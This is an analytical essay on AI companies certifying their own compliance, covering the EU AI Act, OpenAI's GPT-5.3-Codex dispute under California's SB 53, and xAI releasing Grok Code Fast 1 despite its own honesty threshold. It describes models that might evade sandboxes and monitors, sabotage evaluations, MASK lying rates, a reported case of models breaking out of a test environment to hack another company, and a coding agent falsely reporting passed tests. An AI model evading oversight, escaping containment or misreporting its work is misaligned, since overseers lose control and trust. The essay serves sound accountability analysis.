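# When AI Companies and Agencies Certify Their Own Compliance and Documents Say Otherwise

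## How compliance is declared and how documents come to light

Self-certification is an organisation's declaration that its own system complies with the rules, made without outside approval. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence. Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the makers of many products sold in Europe sign their own declarations of conformity. Much AI regulation works the same way. A company that builds a hiring tool, or an agency that uses a model to select welfare claims for investigation, examines its own system, concludes that it meets the rules and records that conclusion. A dispute begins when somebody else obtains a test report, a log or source code that seems inconsistent with the declaration.

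Either the developer, which builds an AI system or model, or the deployer, which uses it, may declare that it complies. Sometimes they are the same organisation. When a deployer tests a product before buying it, this customer's check has some value because a buyer has more reason than a seller to look for faults. But the buyer often sees only what the seller shows it, and once it relies on the system, it has its own interest in the system being lawful. A third-party audit is an assessment by a body that neither built nor uses the system.

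Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an auditor's independence on four levels. From least to most independent, these are self-review, review by a second team in the same organisation, review by a separate organisation that the audited party pays, and review by a body that someone else appoints and pays and that has enforceable rights of access. They note that the audited party pays for most third-party audits of algorithms.

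### Who does the checking under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, provides for both self-certification and outside assessment. Before any high-risk system is sold or used, its "provider", usually the developer, must show through a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

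Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, the developers of most systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, known as Annex III, must assess their own compliance through a procedure called internal control, without an outside body. The list includes education, employment and law enforcement. Springlex's copy of *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) gives the three steps. The developer verifies that its quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, complies with the Act. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after release match that documentation. None of these steps requires a separate team, so the engineers who wrote the documentation may also approve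 it.

The rules differ for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their developers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are detailed specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent assessor appointed by a national authority. (If the police or immigration authorities are to use the system, a public regulator takes the assessor's place.) Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It then keeps the quality management system under surveillance and can run further tests on the AI system. Under internal control, the developer must still monitor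 its product, but no outside assessor routinely follows up.

Oddly, while harmonised standards are missing, the developer of a face-recognition system must use an outside assessor, but the developer of a system that ranks job applicants still assesses its own compliance, with less to measure it against.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies their top grade for independence. That looks generous, since Article 43 generally lets the developer choose any notified body, and Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the contracts between such assessors and the companies they assess.

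AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, goes through the product's existing assessment procedure. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, warned that a proposed amendment would have let some of these assessments cover the company's procedures without examining the AI system itself. The final amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, closed that gap by requiring assessment of the quality management system and keeping the checks on technical documentation. It also confirms that if the product's own law offers a route based on standards, a manufacturer need not use an outside assessor merely because the product contains high-risk AI.

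The same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products, so disputes about whether a developer truthfully declared that it had met them are still to come. Before making that declaration, a developer also decides alone whether the requirements apply to a system on the Annex III list. The system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm. The recitals to the amendment, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirm that a developer who relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system, and that national authorities should be able to request the assessment.

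### Why lawmakers let developers judge themselves

In *Recital 125*, European lawmakers accepted that the complexity and risks of these systems call for an outside procedure, but limited its use "at least in an initial phase", citing the current experience of professional certifiers and the different nature of the risks. This is an argument about capacity, not a claim that self-assessment is better, and later delays support it. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it reported delays in designating both national authorities and assessment bodies. If the law had required outside assessment of every hiring tool and exam-marking system, there would have been hardly any assessors to do the work. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment later, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the resources.

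Cost and speed also affect the choice of procedure. In its general guide to product rules, which Jacobs and colleagues quote, the Commission tells lawmakers to choose the least onerous procedure that suits the product and its hazards. An outside assessment brings fees and delays, which burden small firms most.

Another argument for self-certification is expertise, since the developer has the code, the training data and the people who know where the weak points are. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, give this argument some practical support. They had earlier assessed EmoPy, open-source software that reads emotions from faces, against a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Nobody was developing EmoPy any more, so they could list its defects but not fix them. They then rebuilt the system and assessed the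 new version, but its data contained too little information on race and age for a fairness analysis, a statistical check of whether a system treats groups of people differently. When they reassessed the system after changing the data and improving the model, it was more accurate and met the criteria they examined.

Autischer and colleagues examined only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness, partly for lack of time. They state that this kind of structured self-certification is not legal compliance. A company selling a product might have left out these limits and described the product only as "certified".

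Self-certification thus assumes honest reporting, including about how much the assessment covered. It also assumes clear rules. A developer that declares its data "sufficiently representative" before anyone has settled what that means is unlikely to be proved wrong. Commenting on the draft Act, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, called for lawmakers to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and strengthen the safeguards around internal checks. Five years later, the amendment's recitals still list late standards among the reasons for delay.

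Finally, someone must be able to check declarations against the facts, or false ones will go unpunished. The amended Act gives regulators the means to do this. For the systems it supervises, the Commission's AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, order access to a system and fine a company for misleading answers. It is unclear whether regulators will have the staff to use such powers often enough to worry developers.

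### What the documents can prove

The technical documentation that the Act requires is for national authorities and notified bodies, and the public has no general right to read it. Outsiders who doubt a declaration must rely on whatever system documentation they can get, a term that covers any record of how a system was built, tested or used. Different kinds of records vary a good deal in what they can establish.

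| Document | What it can establish | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Test report or fairness analysis | What testers measured, on one version and one set of data | How the system performs elsewhere or after an update |
| Impact assessment | Which risks the organisation had foreseen, and when | Whether the harm occurred or the safeguards worked |
| Source code | Which steps and rules the programmers wrote | Which version ran, with what settings; how a trained model behaves |
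| Logs | What the system did at particular moments | Anything that the log did not capture |
| Internal rules | What managers told staff to do | What staff did |
| System card (a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) | What the developer told the public at release | Whether the underlying tests bear it out |
| Safety framework (a published policy on which capabilities or test results trigger which safeguards) | What the developer promised | Whether it kept the promise |

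A document may also be false or altered. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank records by who could have tampered with them unnoticed. The system's own account ranks lowest. Logs controlled by the system's provider rank next, since the provider can rewrite them but the system cannot. Signed records lodged with an outside witness rank higher, because any later change leaves a trace. Records made inside protected computing environments that prove which code was running rank highest, because the provider cannot invent an entry in the first place.

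Few of the documents that reach journalists or courts are likely to meet the upper grades. This matters less when a document is unfavourable to the company, because the ranking is designed to catch companies that alter records in their own favour, and a company has little reason to forge a test report that embarrasses it. Suspicion falls instead on whoever passed the document on.

A genuine record can also mislead by covering less than its reader supposes. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that "integrity is not coverage" and cite a firm that monitored 3,413 public web addresses but excluded 82 because its readings might have been incomplete. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the firm's instrument. A digital fingerprint of such a file would pass every test of authenticity but cover only the part before the cutoff. They propose that each important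 record include a note on whether the observation was completed, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. The same questions apply to a leaked spreadsheet.

### How outsiders obtain them

The simplest way to find a discrepancy is to compare two published documents, such as a safety framework and the system card for a later model, and look for a promise that the developer did not keep. Laws that require publication make this easier. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The documents' authenticity is rarely in doubt, since the organisation put its name to both. But the organisation also chose the wording of both, and vague wording is hard to contradict.

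Freedom-of-information requests, which are legal demands that a public body release records it holds, can uncover more internal documents. They work well for agency records but badly for company records, which they can reach only if a public customer holds copies. The documents released are almost certainly genuine, but they may well be incomplete, because officials can withhold or black out passages, often to protect commercial secrets or fraud controls. A response may take months or years.

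Leaks, by contrast, can quickly reveal the passages that an official would have blacked out, but the source decides what to copy and may have a grievance. Journalists then have to establish that the papers are real, typically by finding a second source or by asking the organisation, which sometimes confirms they are real when it complains about the leak.

In a lawsuit, a court can compel a party to hand over records, and lawyers can question witnesses about them under oath. Lawsuits offer the best chance to learn what a document meant to the people who wrote it. But someone has to sue first, on grounds that a court will hear. Much of the material may stay under seal, and a settlement can end the search early.

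Technical recovery means extracting evidence from the system itself by reading a device's memory, taking software apart or reconstructing deleted files. An outside expert recovered crash data from a Tesla this way. The method can produce records that an organisation says it does not have, but it takes rare skills, and the expert must be able to show that the recovery did not change the data.

### When a document contradicts a claim

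A document can appear to conflict with a declaration without refuting it, so a claim counts as contradicted only if the evidence passes four tests.

1. The claim was specific. "We take fairness seriously" cannot be contradicted by any spreadsheet. "Our tests found no significant difference between men and women" can.
2. The document is authentic. It comes from where it appears to come from, and nobody has altered it or cut it in a way that changes its meaning.
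3. The claim and the document concern the same system, the same version and the same period. Article 43 itself treats a declaration as tied to a version, because a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Systems that keep learning after release blur the line, since changes that the developer planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial.
4. No reasonable reading reconciles the two. The organisation's reply carries most weight here. A fair approach is to read the claim as its intended audience would have read it at the time. An ingenious reading that a lawyer discovers afterwards should not rescue it, and a hostile reading that no contemporary would have adopted should not sink it.

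A claim can be unsupported even if no document contradicts it, because the organisation may never have produced any evidence for it. When a document does contradict a claim, the person who signed the claim was not necessarily lying, since they may never have seen the document.

In an invented example, a company called Larkfield sells software that shortlists job applicants. In March it declares that version 3 shortlists men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other. In May a former employee leaks an internal test report in which the software shortlisted 31 per cent of the men and 19 per cent of the women, a gap of twelve points. Larkfield admits that the report is real, and its claim was specific enough that no charitable reading can reconcile the two.

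But the report's first page gives the version as 2.4 and the test date as the previous October, and its last page recommends the retraining that led to version 3. The report doesn't cover the same system, version and period as Larkfield's claim about version 3, so it doesn't contradict that claim. That doesn't prove the claim, and a reporter should still ask for the test results on version 3. The leak would be far more damaging if Larkfield had made the same declaration about version 2.4 while customers were using it.

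## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and California's frontier AI law

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long programming tasks with little supervision. Within a week the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The group compared two documents OpenAI had published, its safety framework and the model's system card, and argued that the company had skipped a safeguard the framework required.

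### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California was the first US state to pass a law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, sets out the duties at stake here. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it will prevent its models from causing a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It must follow that framework, and it must not make misleading statements about its compliance. (Other parts of the law deal with incident reports and whistleblowers.)

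Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that this was a low bar, since a company need only adopt a "voluntary safety plan" of its choice, describe it honestly and keep to it until it changes the plan. Lawmakers wrote the requirements in the EU's AI Act, but under SB 53 a Californian developer writes most of them itself, so SB 53 takes self-certification further.

Some people think that is the right design. Gallagher's Midas Project article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher partly agrees, but would have an independent body of experts define them rather than the companies.

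The California Legislature authorized the Attorney General to enforce the law through a civil penalty. Gallagher puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, at a time when investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid a fine of a few million. Gallagher points out that no independent body settles disputes about a framework before a model ships. A company can therefore release a model under a generous reading of its own framework and defend that reading afterward.

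### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers.

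A table in the framework lists the risk at each threshold and the safeguards OpenAI will require. When a model reaches High cyber capability, OpenAI must secure it against theft and guard against misuse before outsiders can use it. OpenAI must also have safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment".

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and may hide them. The misuse safeguards deal with what customers might do with a model, while the misalignment safeguards deal with what the model itself might do when OpenAI's staff are using it. According to the table's risk column, a model that is good at hacking could get round the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring that constrain it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. That description begins with a condition, "In conjunction with a Long-range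 Autonomy capability". The safeguards column contains no such condition, and the dispute grew out of that difference.

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. In April 2025, OpenAI classed it as a "research category", a capability the company was still learning to measure.

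An appendix says that to meet the High standard for misalignment, OpenAI must show that one or more of five claims cover every plausible known route to severe harm. The claims are that the model cannot act autonomously, that it has sound values, that it reliably follows instructions, that oversight would catch and stop it, and that the system around it gives it no way to do harm. Staff put the evidence into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

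### What the system card disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the company's first to receive the High safeguards for cybersecurity. OpenAI called this a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed the warning level on all three of its cyber tests. In the most realistic test, a set of simulated networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

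OpenAI documented its safeguards against misuse at length. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one component, an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests, and the system card lists the weaknesses they found. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal Safeguards Report on misuse and judged the safeguards sufficient.

The card's treatment of misalignment is much shorter, and its wording differs from the framework's in ways that matter.

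| Point at issue | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When misalignment safeguards apply | At High cyber capability, "for large-scale internal deployment" | When High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| How to show that a model lacks autonomy | "Long-range Autonomy capability evaluations show the model cannot act autonomously" | No "robust evaluations" yet; OpenAI relied on substitutes |
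| Oversight inside the company | Oversight that "detects and prevents" harm | Monitoring that is not "adequate for a Safeguards Report" |

The monitoring fell short because it was asynchronous, meaning it reviewed the model's actions too late to stop them. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, this way for five months and believed the results pointed to a low propensity for misalignment. The company was stricter with itself here than it had to be, since the framework's appendix lists asynchronous monitoring among the safeguards that might support a claim of reliable oversight.

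OpenAI relied on proxies for autonomy such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. A good score shows that a model can finish difficult technical jobs and is a rough guide to whether it could run an attack for days without help.

OpenAI addressed the mismatch in a note in the card, writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Readers might think that any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability required the safeguards, whatever the model's autonomy. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when a model had both capabilities, and that it would make this more explicit in a future version.

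### The Midas Project's argument and OpenAI's reply

Nolan and Gallagher both report the allegation. Set out in full, with one step that they leave implicit, it runs as follows.

1. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its published safety framework.
2. The framework requires misalignment safeguards of a High standard when OpenAI deploys a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale.
3. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability.
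4. OpenAI deployed the model internally on a large scale. (This is the implicit step.)
5. The safeguards were not in place.

If all five are true, OpenAI broke its framework and therefore the law.

The third premise holds because OpenAI states in the card that the precautionary rating activates the associated safeguards, which it describes as "a necessary precaution". Without that statement, OpenAI might have argued that a precautionary rating triggers nothing, because the model may not have reached the threshold.

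The fourth is nearly as safe. The framework does not define "large-scale", but the monitoring covered all use of Codex within the company through its standard tools. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the company had shipped GPT-5.3-Codex much faster by using the model itself. OpenAI's engineers had used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its deployment.

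OpenAI has not really contested the fifth premise either. It said that the framework did not require the safeguards, rather than trying to show that one of the framework's other claims, such as sound values, covered the risk. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with frontier safety laws, including SB 53. The spokesperson said that the model had completed the full testing and governance process. It had also not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, the spokesperson said, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

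So the argument is mostly about the second premise. The Midas Project also argued that even if OpenAI's reading prevailed, OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that, even then, a company that finds its own rules unclear should clarify them before it releases the model. OpenAI published its clarification in the document that announced the release.

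### Which reading fits the text

The framework's wording favours the Midas Project's position. The table's safeguards column explicitly ties misuse safeguards to external deployment and misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. The drafters could have listed long-range autonomy there if they had wanted it as a further condition.

OpenAI's reading also makes the separate line under cybersecurity largely redundant. Elsewhere, the framework already proposes a misalignment safeguards report for any model that has long-range autonomy and rates High in any tracked category, which would include a model that was both autonomous and a capable hacker. The cybersecurity line makes more sense if it covers models that are capable hackers but whose autonomy is low or unknown.

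The appendix also lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one way to meet the High standard, which suggests that the standard applies even to models without autonomy. This evidence is not conclusive, because the appendix covers several categories of risk and OpenAI described its examples as illustrative.

OpenAI does have a case, though. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it. The only risk in the cybersecurity row that internal misalignment safeguards could address begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If that risk arises only when a model has that capability, a reader could fairly conclude that the safeguard applies only then too.

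Stein-Perlman (2025) noticed the problem in April 2025, days after OpenAI published the framework and ten months before the dispute. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. He added in a footnote that they might apply only if a model also had long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". In the same review, he called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety".

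Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz agreed, and reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the company's explanations unconvincing. But all three wrote after the accusation. Stein-Perlman's doubt carries more weight because he expressed it before there was a dispute.

The Midas Project's reading is better, but it isn't the only reasonable one, so the wording alone is not quite enough to support a finding of contradiction against OpenAI.

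### Whether the model lacked long-range autonomy

Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, so the company needs good grounds for saying that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it.

The card reports some evidence that it might have. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had early access to the model and found it kept making meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks. It was still producing new results after "tens of hours of analysis" and at least 50 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. OpenAI's own testers concluded that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario it kept control of a hacked machine over an unreliable connection, which took sustained trial and error.

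None of this proves long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it. CAISI's experts were using the model to look for software bugs, and OpenAI does not say in the card how much the experts steered it. Searching for bugs also falls short of carrying out an attack. Other results count against such autonomy. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, a security company, gave it under realistic constraints. It also failed OpenAI's hardest tests of evading a network's defences.

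A fair summary of the evidence in February would have been that the model could work for a long time, that its limits were uncertain and that nobody had a good test. OpenAI gave a more favourable account, writing that it did not yet have evidence that the model had the autonomy needed to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. Given CAISI's findings a few pages earlier, it would have been more accurate to say that OpenAI did not yet have proof.

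Mowshowitz criticizes this reasoning as inconsistent. OpenAI could not rule out High capability in either cybersecurity or autonomy, but it treated the model as High in cybersecurity and as lacking that capability in autonomy. Had the company applied the same caution to both, even its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards.

In OpenAI's defence, its framework does not commit it to assuming the worst about every capability, but leaves the judgement to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders, based on all the available evidence. OpenAI had also set warning levels in advance for cyber capability but not for autonomy. However, OpenAI was itself responsible for the missing thresholds. In April 2025 it undertook to work towards rigorous tests of long-range autonomy. Ten months later, it relied on the absence of a finding of long-range autonomy, even though it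 had no robust way to make one.

Tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave a further reason for caution. When told to sabotage AI research, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for its predecessor. According to OpenAI's card, Apollo noted that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's defence is an argument of this kind. However, Apollo's tasks were short, and the model did not have to hide its actions from realistic monitoring. Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived its users.

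OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy is therefore unsupported, though not contradicted. Calling the claim unsupported is a more modest charge than the Midas Project's, but the documents support it better because it does not depend on any particular reading of the framework's table.

Another, weaker argument against OpenAI relies on SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Gallagher contrasts the card's introduction, where OpenAI says that the High rating activates the "associated safeguards", with the admissions on page 29. Someone who read only the introduction could easily believe that every safeguard was in place. But the admissions are in the same document, in plain language, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI concealed them. The company's statement that it was "confident" of its compliance is an opinion about a disputed text.

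### No public ruling, and a new document

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. No penalty or lawsuit by the office over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public by early December 2026. An investigation may be under way, may have ended without public notice, or may never have begun. No one with the power to demand the internal Safeguards Report, or the records of the Safety Advisory Group's discussion of autonomy, has publicly settled what the framework meant.

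On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that it is now the company's framework for the purposes of the California law. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework reuses the old definition of High cyber capability almost word for word, now as "Tier 2", but drops the rule that tied this level to misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI instead commits to applying "appropriate" measures that bring risks down to "acceptable levels". The new framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight.

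If a watchdog repeated the Midas Project's exercise with this document, it would find far less to compare. It would have to argue that a safeguard was inappropriate or a risk was unacceptable, but OpenAI decides which safeguards are appropriate and which risks are acceptable.

The change also raises a question about the first premise. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally required framework in February, breaking it meant breaking SB 53. Otherwise, the Midas Project would have had to rely on the ban on misleading statements. In its reply to Nolan, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant, but not whether the law bound the company to it. This weakly suggests that OpenAI accepted it as the relevant document.

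Anthropic, a rival developer, had made the same division before the law took effect, publishing a compliance framework for SB 53 while keeping its more detailed commitments in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher considers the compliance framework much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

Understandably, a company's lawyers would want two documents. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI did break the law, concedes that SB 53 in effect punishes the company for making good commitments and admitting that it had not met them. A developer with a vague framework and a thin system card would have given the Midas Project no basis for its allegation. Splitting the documents lets a company make ambitious promises without being legally liable for each one, but then nobody can enforce the promises that matter most.

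In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reports that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased system, so the episode does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. But given this apparent autonomy, OpenAI's own reading of the framework would now seem to require the safeguards for models like these.

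In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had promised six months earlier to make its intended meaning explicit.

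## xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 and its own honesty threshold

An earlier case, involving Elon Musk's company xAI, leaves less room for interpretation than the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over a line in a table, because xAI's rule was a number. In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework under which it would deploy a model only if the model lied on fewer than half the questions in a particular test. Six days later xAI reported a rate of 71.9 per cent for a new model, Grok Code Fast 1, but released it anyway.

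### How MASK measures lying

The test is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025. It measures honesty separately from accuracy. A model that repeats an error in its training data is inaccurate, but it isn't lying. MASK tests whether a model gives one answer to a neutral question and a contrary answer under pressure.

Each item therefore needs two prompts. In an example from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), one prompt casts the model as a marketing assistant who must persuade tourists to visit San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The other prompt puts the same question to an ordinary assistant. The test treats the ordinary assistant's answer as what the model "believes" and counts the marketing assistant's answer as a lie if it differs.

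xAI calculates the "dishonesty rate" as the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and nor do answers to questions on which the model has no settled belief. A model with a rate of 50 per cent may therefore be honest much less than half the time. Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied on 63 per cent of the questions and was honest on only 14 per cent.

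This is doubtful evidence about safety. A model might treat the zoo scene as role play, or recognise it as a test, as a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post objected. Stein-Perlman himself complains that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". It measures whether a model will say false things when its instructions seem to call for them, whereas he worries about models that would have their own aims and behave well in tests to hide them. He also thinks a limit of 50 per cent would be far too high even if MASK were relevant.

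### The rule and the score

xAI came late to publishing safety policies. Fortune (2025) reported that it had joined other developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 in promising openness about risk assessments, but released Grok 4, its main model, in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from that February, the company had said it would update the policy within three months. It took six.

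The finished *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August, makes deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). The rule is listed under loss of control, meaning scenarios in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive could make such scenarios more likely. The framework's only other numerical limit for deployment is that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

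The Midas Project reports a MASK score of 71.9 per cent for Grok Code Fast 1, and xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) confirms it. xAI also says there that the rate is higher than Grok 4's. It ran the test on the final release version.

As Stein-Perlman noted, xAI doesn't say in the card whether the model met the other limit. xAI reports that the model answered none of a general set of harmful queries and went along with 17 per cent of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test for models that act through software tools. Neither test uses the restricted set that the framework describes.

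### Whether a coding model should be exempt

xAI's explanation is that Grok Code Fast 1 is a tool for programmers. The company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It suggested that its safety training was partly to blame, because this taught the model to answer every query that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. It also judged the overall risk to be low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks useful for making weapons or hacking.

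xAI's first reason for setting aside the honesty result, that people probably wouldn't use the model for general chat, is hard to reconcile with the card's first page. There xAI acknowledges that customers can use the model this way, and gives this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4, including the one for honesty.

Honesty arguably matters more in a coding agent than in a chatbot. A coding agent edits files, runs programs and reports what it has done. If it falsely reports that all the tests passed, a programmer who trusts it may ship broken software, and a supervisor who relies on such reports has lost some control over the agent. Stein-Perlman wondered what analysis of loss of control could exclude agentic coding.

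But the score does not show that Grok Code Fast 1 gives false reports about its own work. xAI ran MASK without the software that lets the model use tools, on questions like the one about mammoths. A model that answers such questions falsely might still report a failed test truthfully. The score of 71.9 was a good reason to check the model's honesty while it was programming, but the card reports no such check.

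xAI's argument about capability is better. A dishonest model that can do little damage is less dangerous than one that can do a lot, and Stein-Perlman himself accepted in 2025 that the risk from misalignment was still very small for this reason. Being weaker than Grok 4 is not the same as being weak, though. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok Code Fast 1 scored 28.7 per cent, while human experts scored 22.1.

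The threshold has no exception for coding models or less capable ones. xAI's only possible defence in the text is in the framework's last section, where it says that the expected benefits of a particular "type of release" may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. A coding model could be such a type, but the only example xAI gives is a model with risky hacking abilities that goes to trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers. Grok Code Fast 1 went to ordinary users through partner companies. xAI also did not say that it was relying on this clause. In the model card, it mentions neither the framework nor the threshold and does not weigh benefits against risks.

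The release contradicted the stated threshold. The rule was specific, xAI published both documents, and the score is for the version that customers received. A reader of the framework in August 2025 would have expected xAI to hold back a model that scored 71.9, or at least to say that it was making an exception. Whether xAI broke the framework as a whole is slightly less certain, because it could try to defend the release under the clause about benefits.

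### How the gap came to light

Stein-Perlman, who also spotted the ambiguity in OpenAI's framework, runs AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks developers' safety practices. He reviewed xAI's framework about two weeks after it came out, and at the end of the review he compared the score in the already public model card with the limit. xAI had not replied when he reposted the review on AI Lab Watch's blog a week after first publishing it.

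The Information, a technology news site, reported the violation at the end of September, the week Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman told its reporter that xAI was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". That is only about half fair. xAI printed the score in a table and commented on it in the text, which a company intent on hiding it would not have done. But the card did not mention the limit, so someone who read only the card would not have known that the model had exceeded it.

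SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, so xAI could not have violated it by releasing the model. The company did break a rule in its own framework, which was a voluntary policy at the time.

### What became of the threshold

Just before the law took effect, xAI (2025) reissued the document as its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated 30 December, and declared that it complied with the California act. The new version kept the MASK limit word for word. xAI had not added an exemption for coding tools in the four months since it released Grok Code Fast 1. Releasing another model above the limit in early 2026 would have raised the question of whether xAI had broken the law, though the framework also kept the clause about benefits.

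In the next version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) no longer mentions MASK or gives any numerical threshold.

| Provision | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Lies on fewer than 1 in 2 MASK questions | Unchanged | No figure |
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 | Unchanged | No figure |
| Exceptions | Benefits may outweigh a benchmark's risks for some releases | Unchanged | Clause removed |
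| Basis for release | The two limits, balanced against other factors | The same, with a review before deployment | xAI determines that the risks are "acceptable" |

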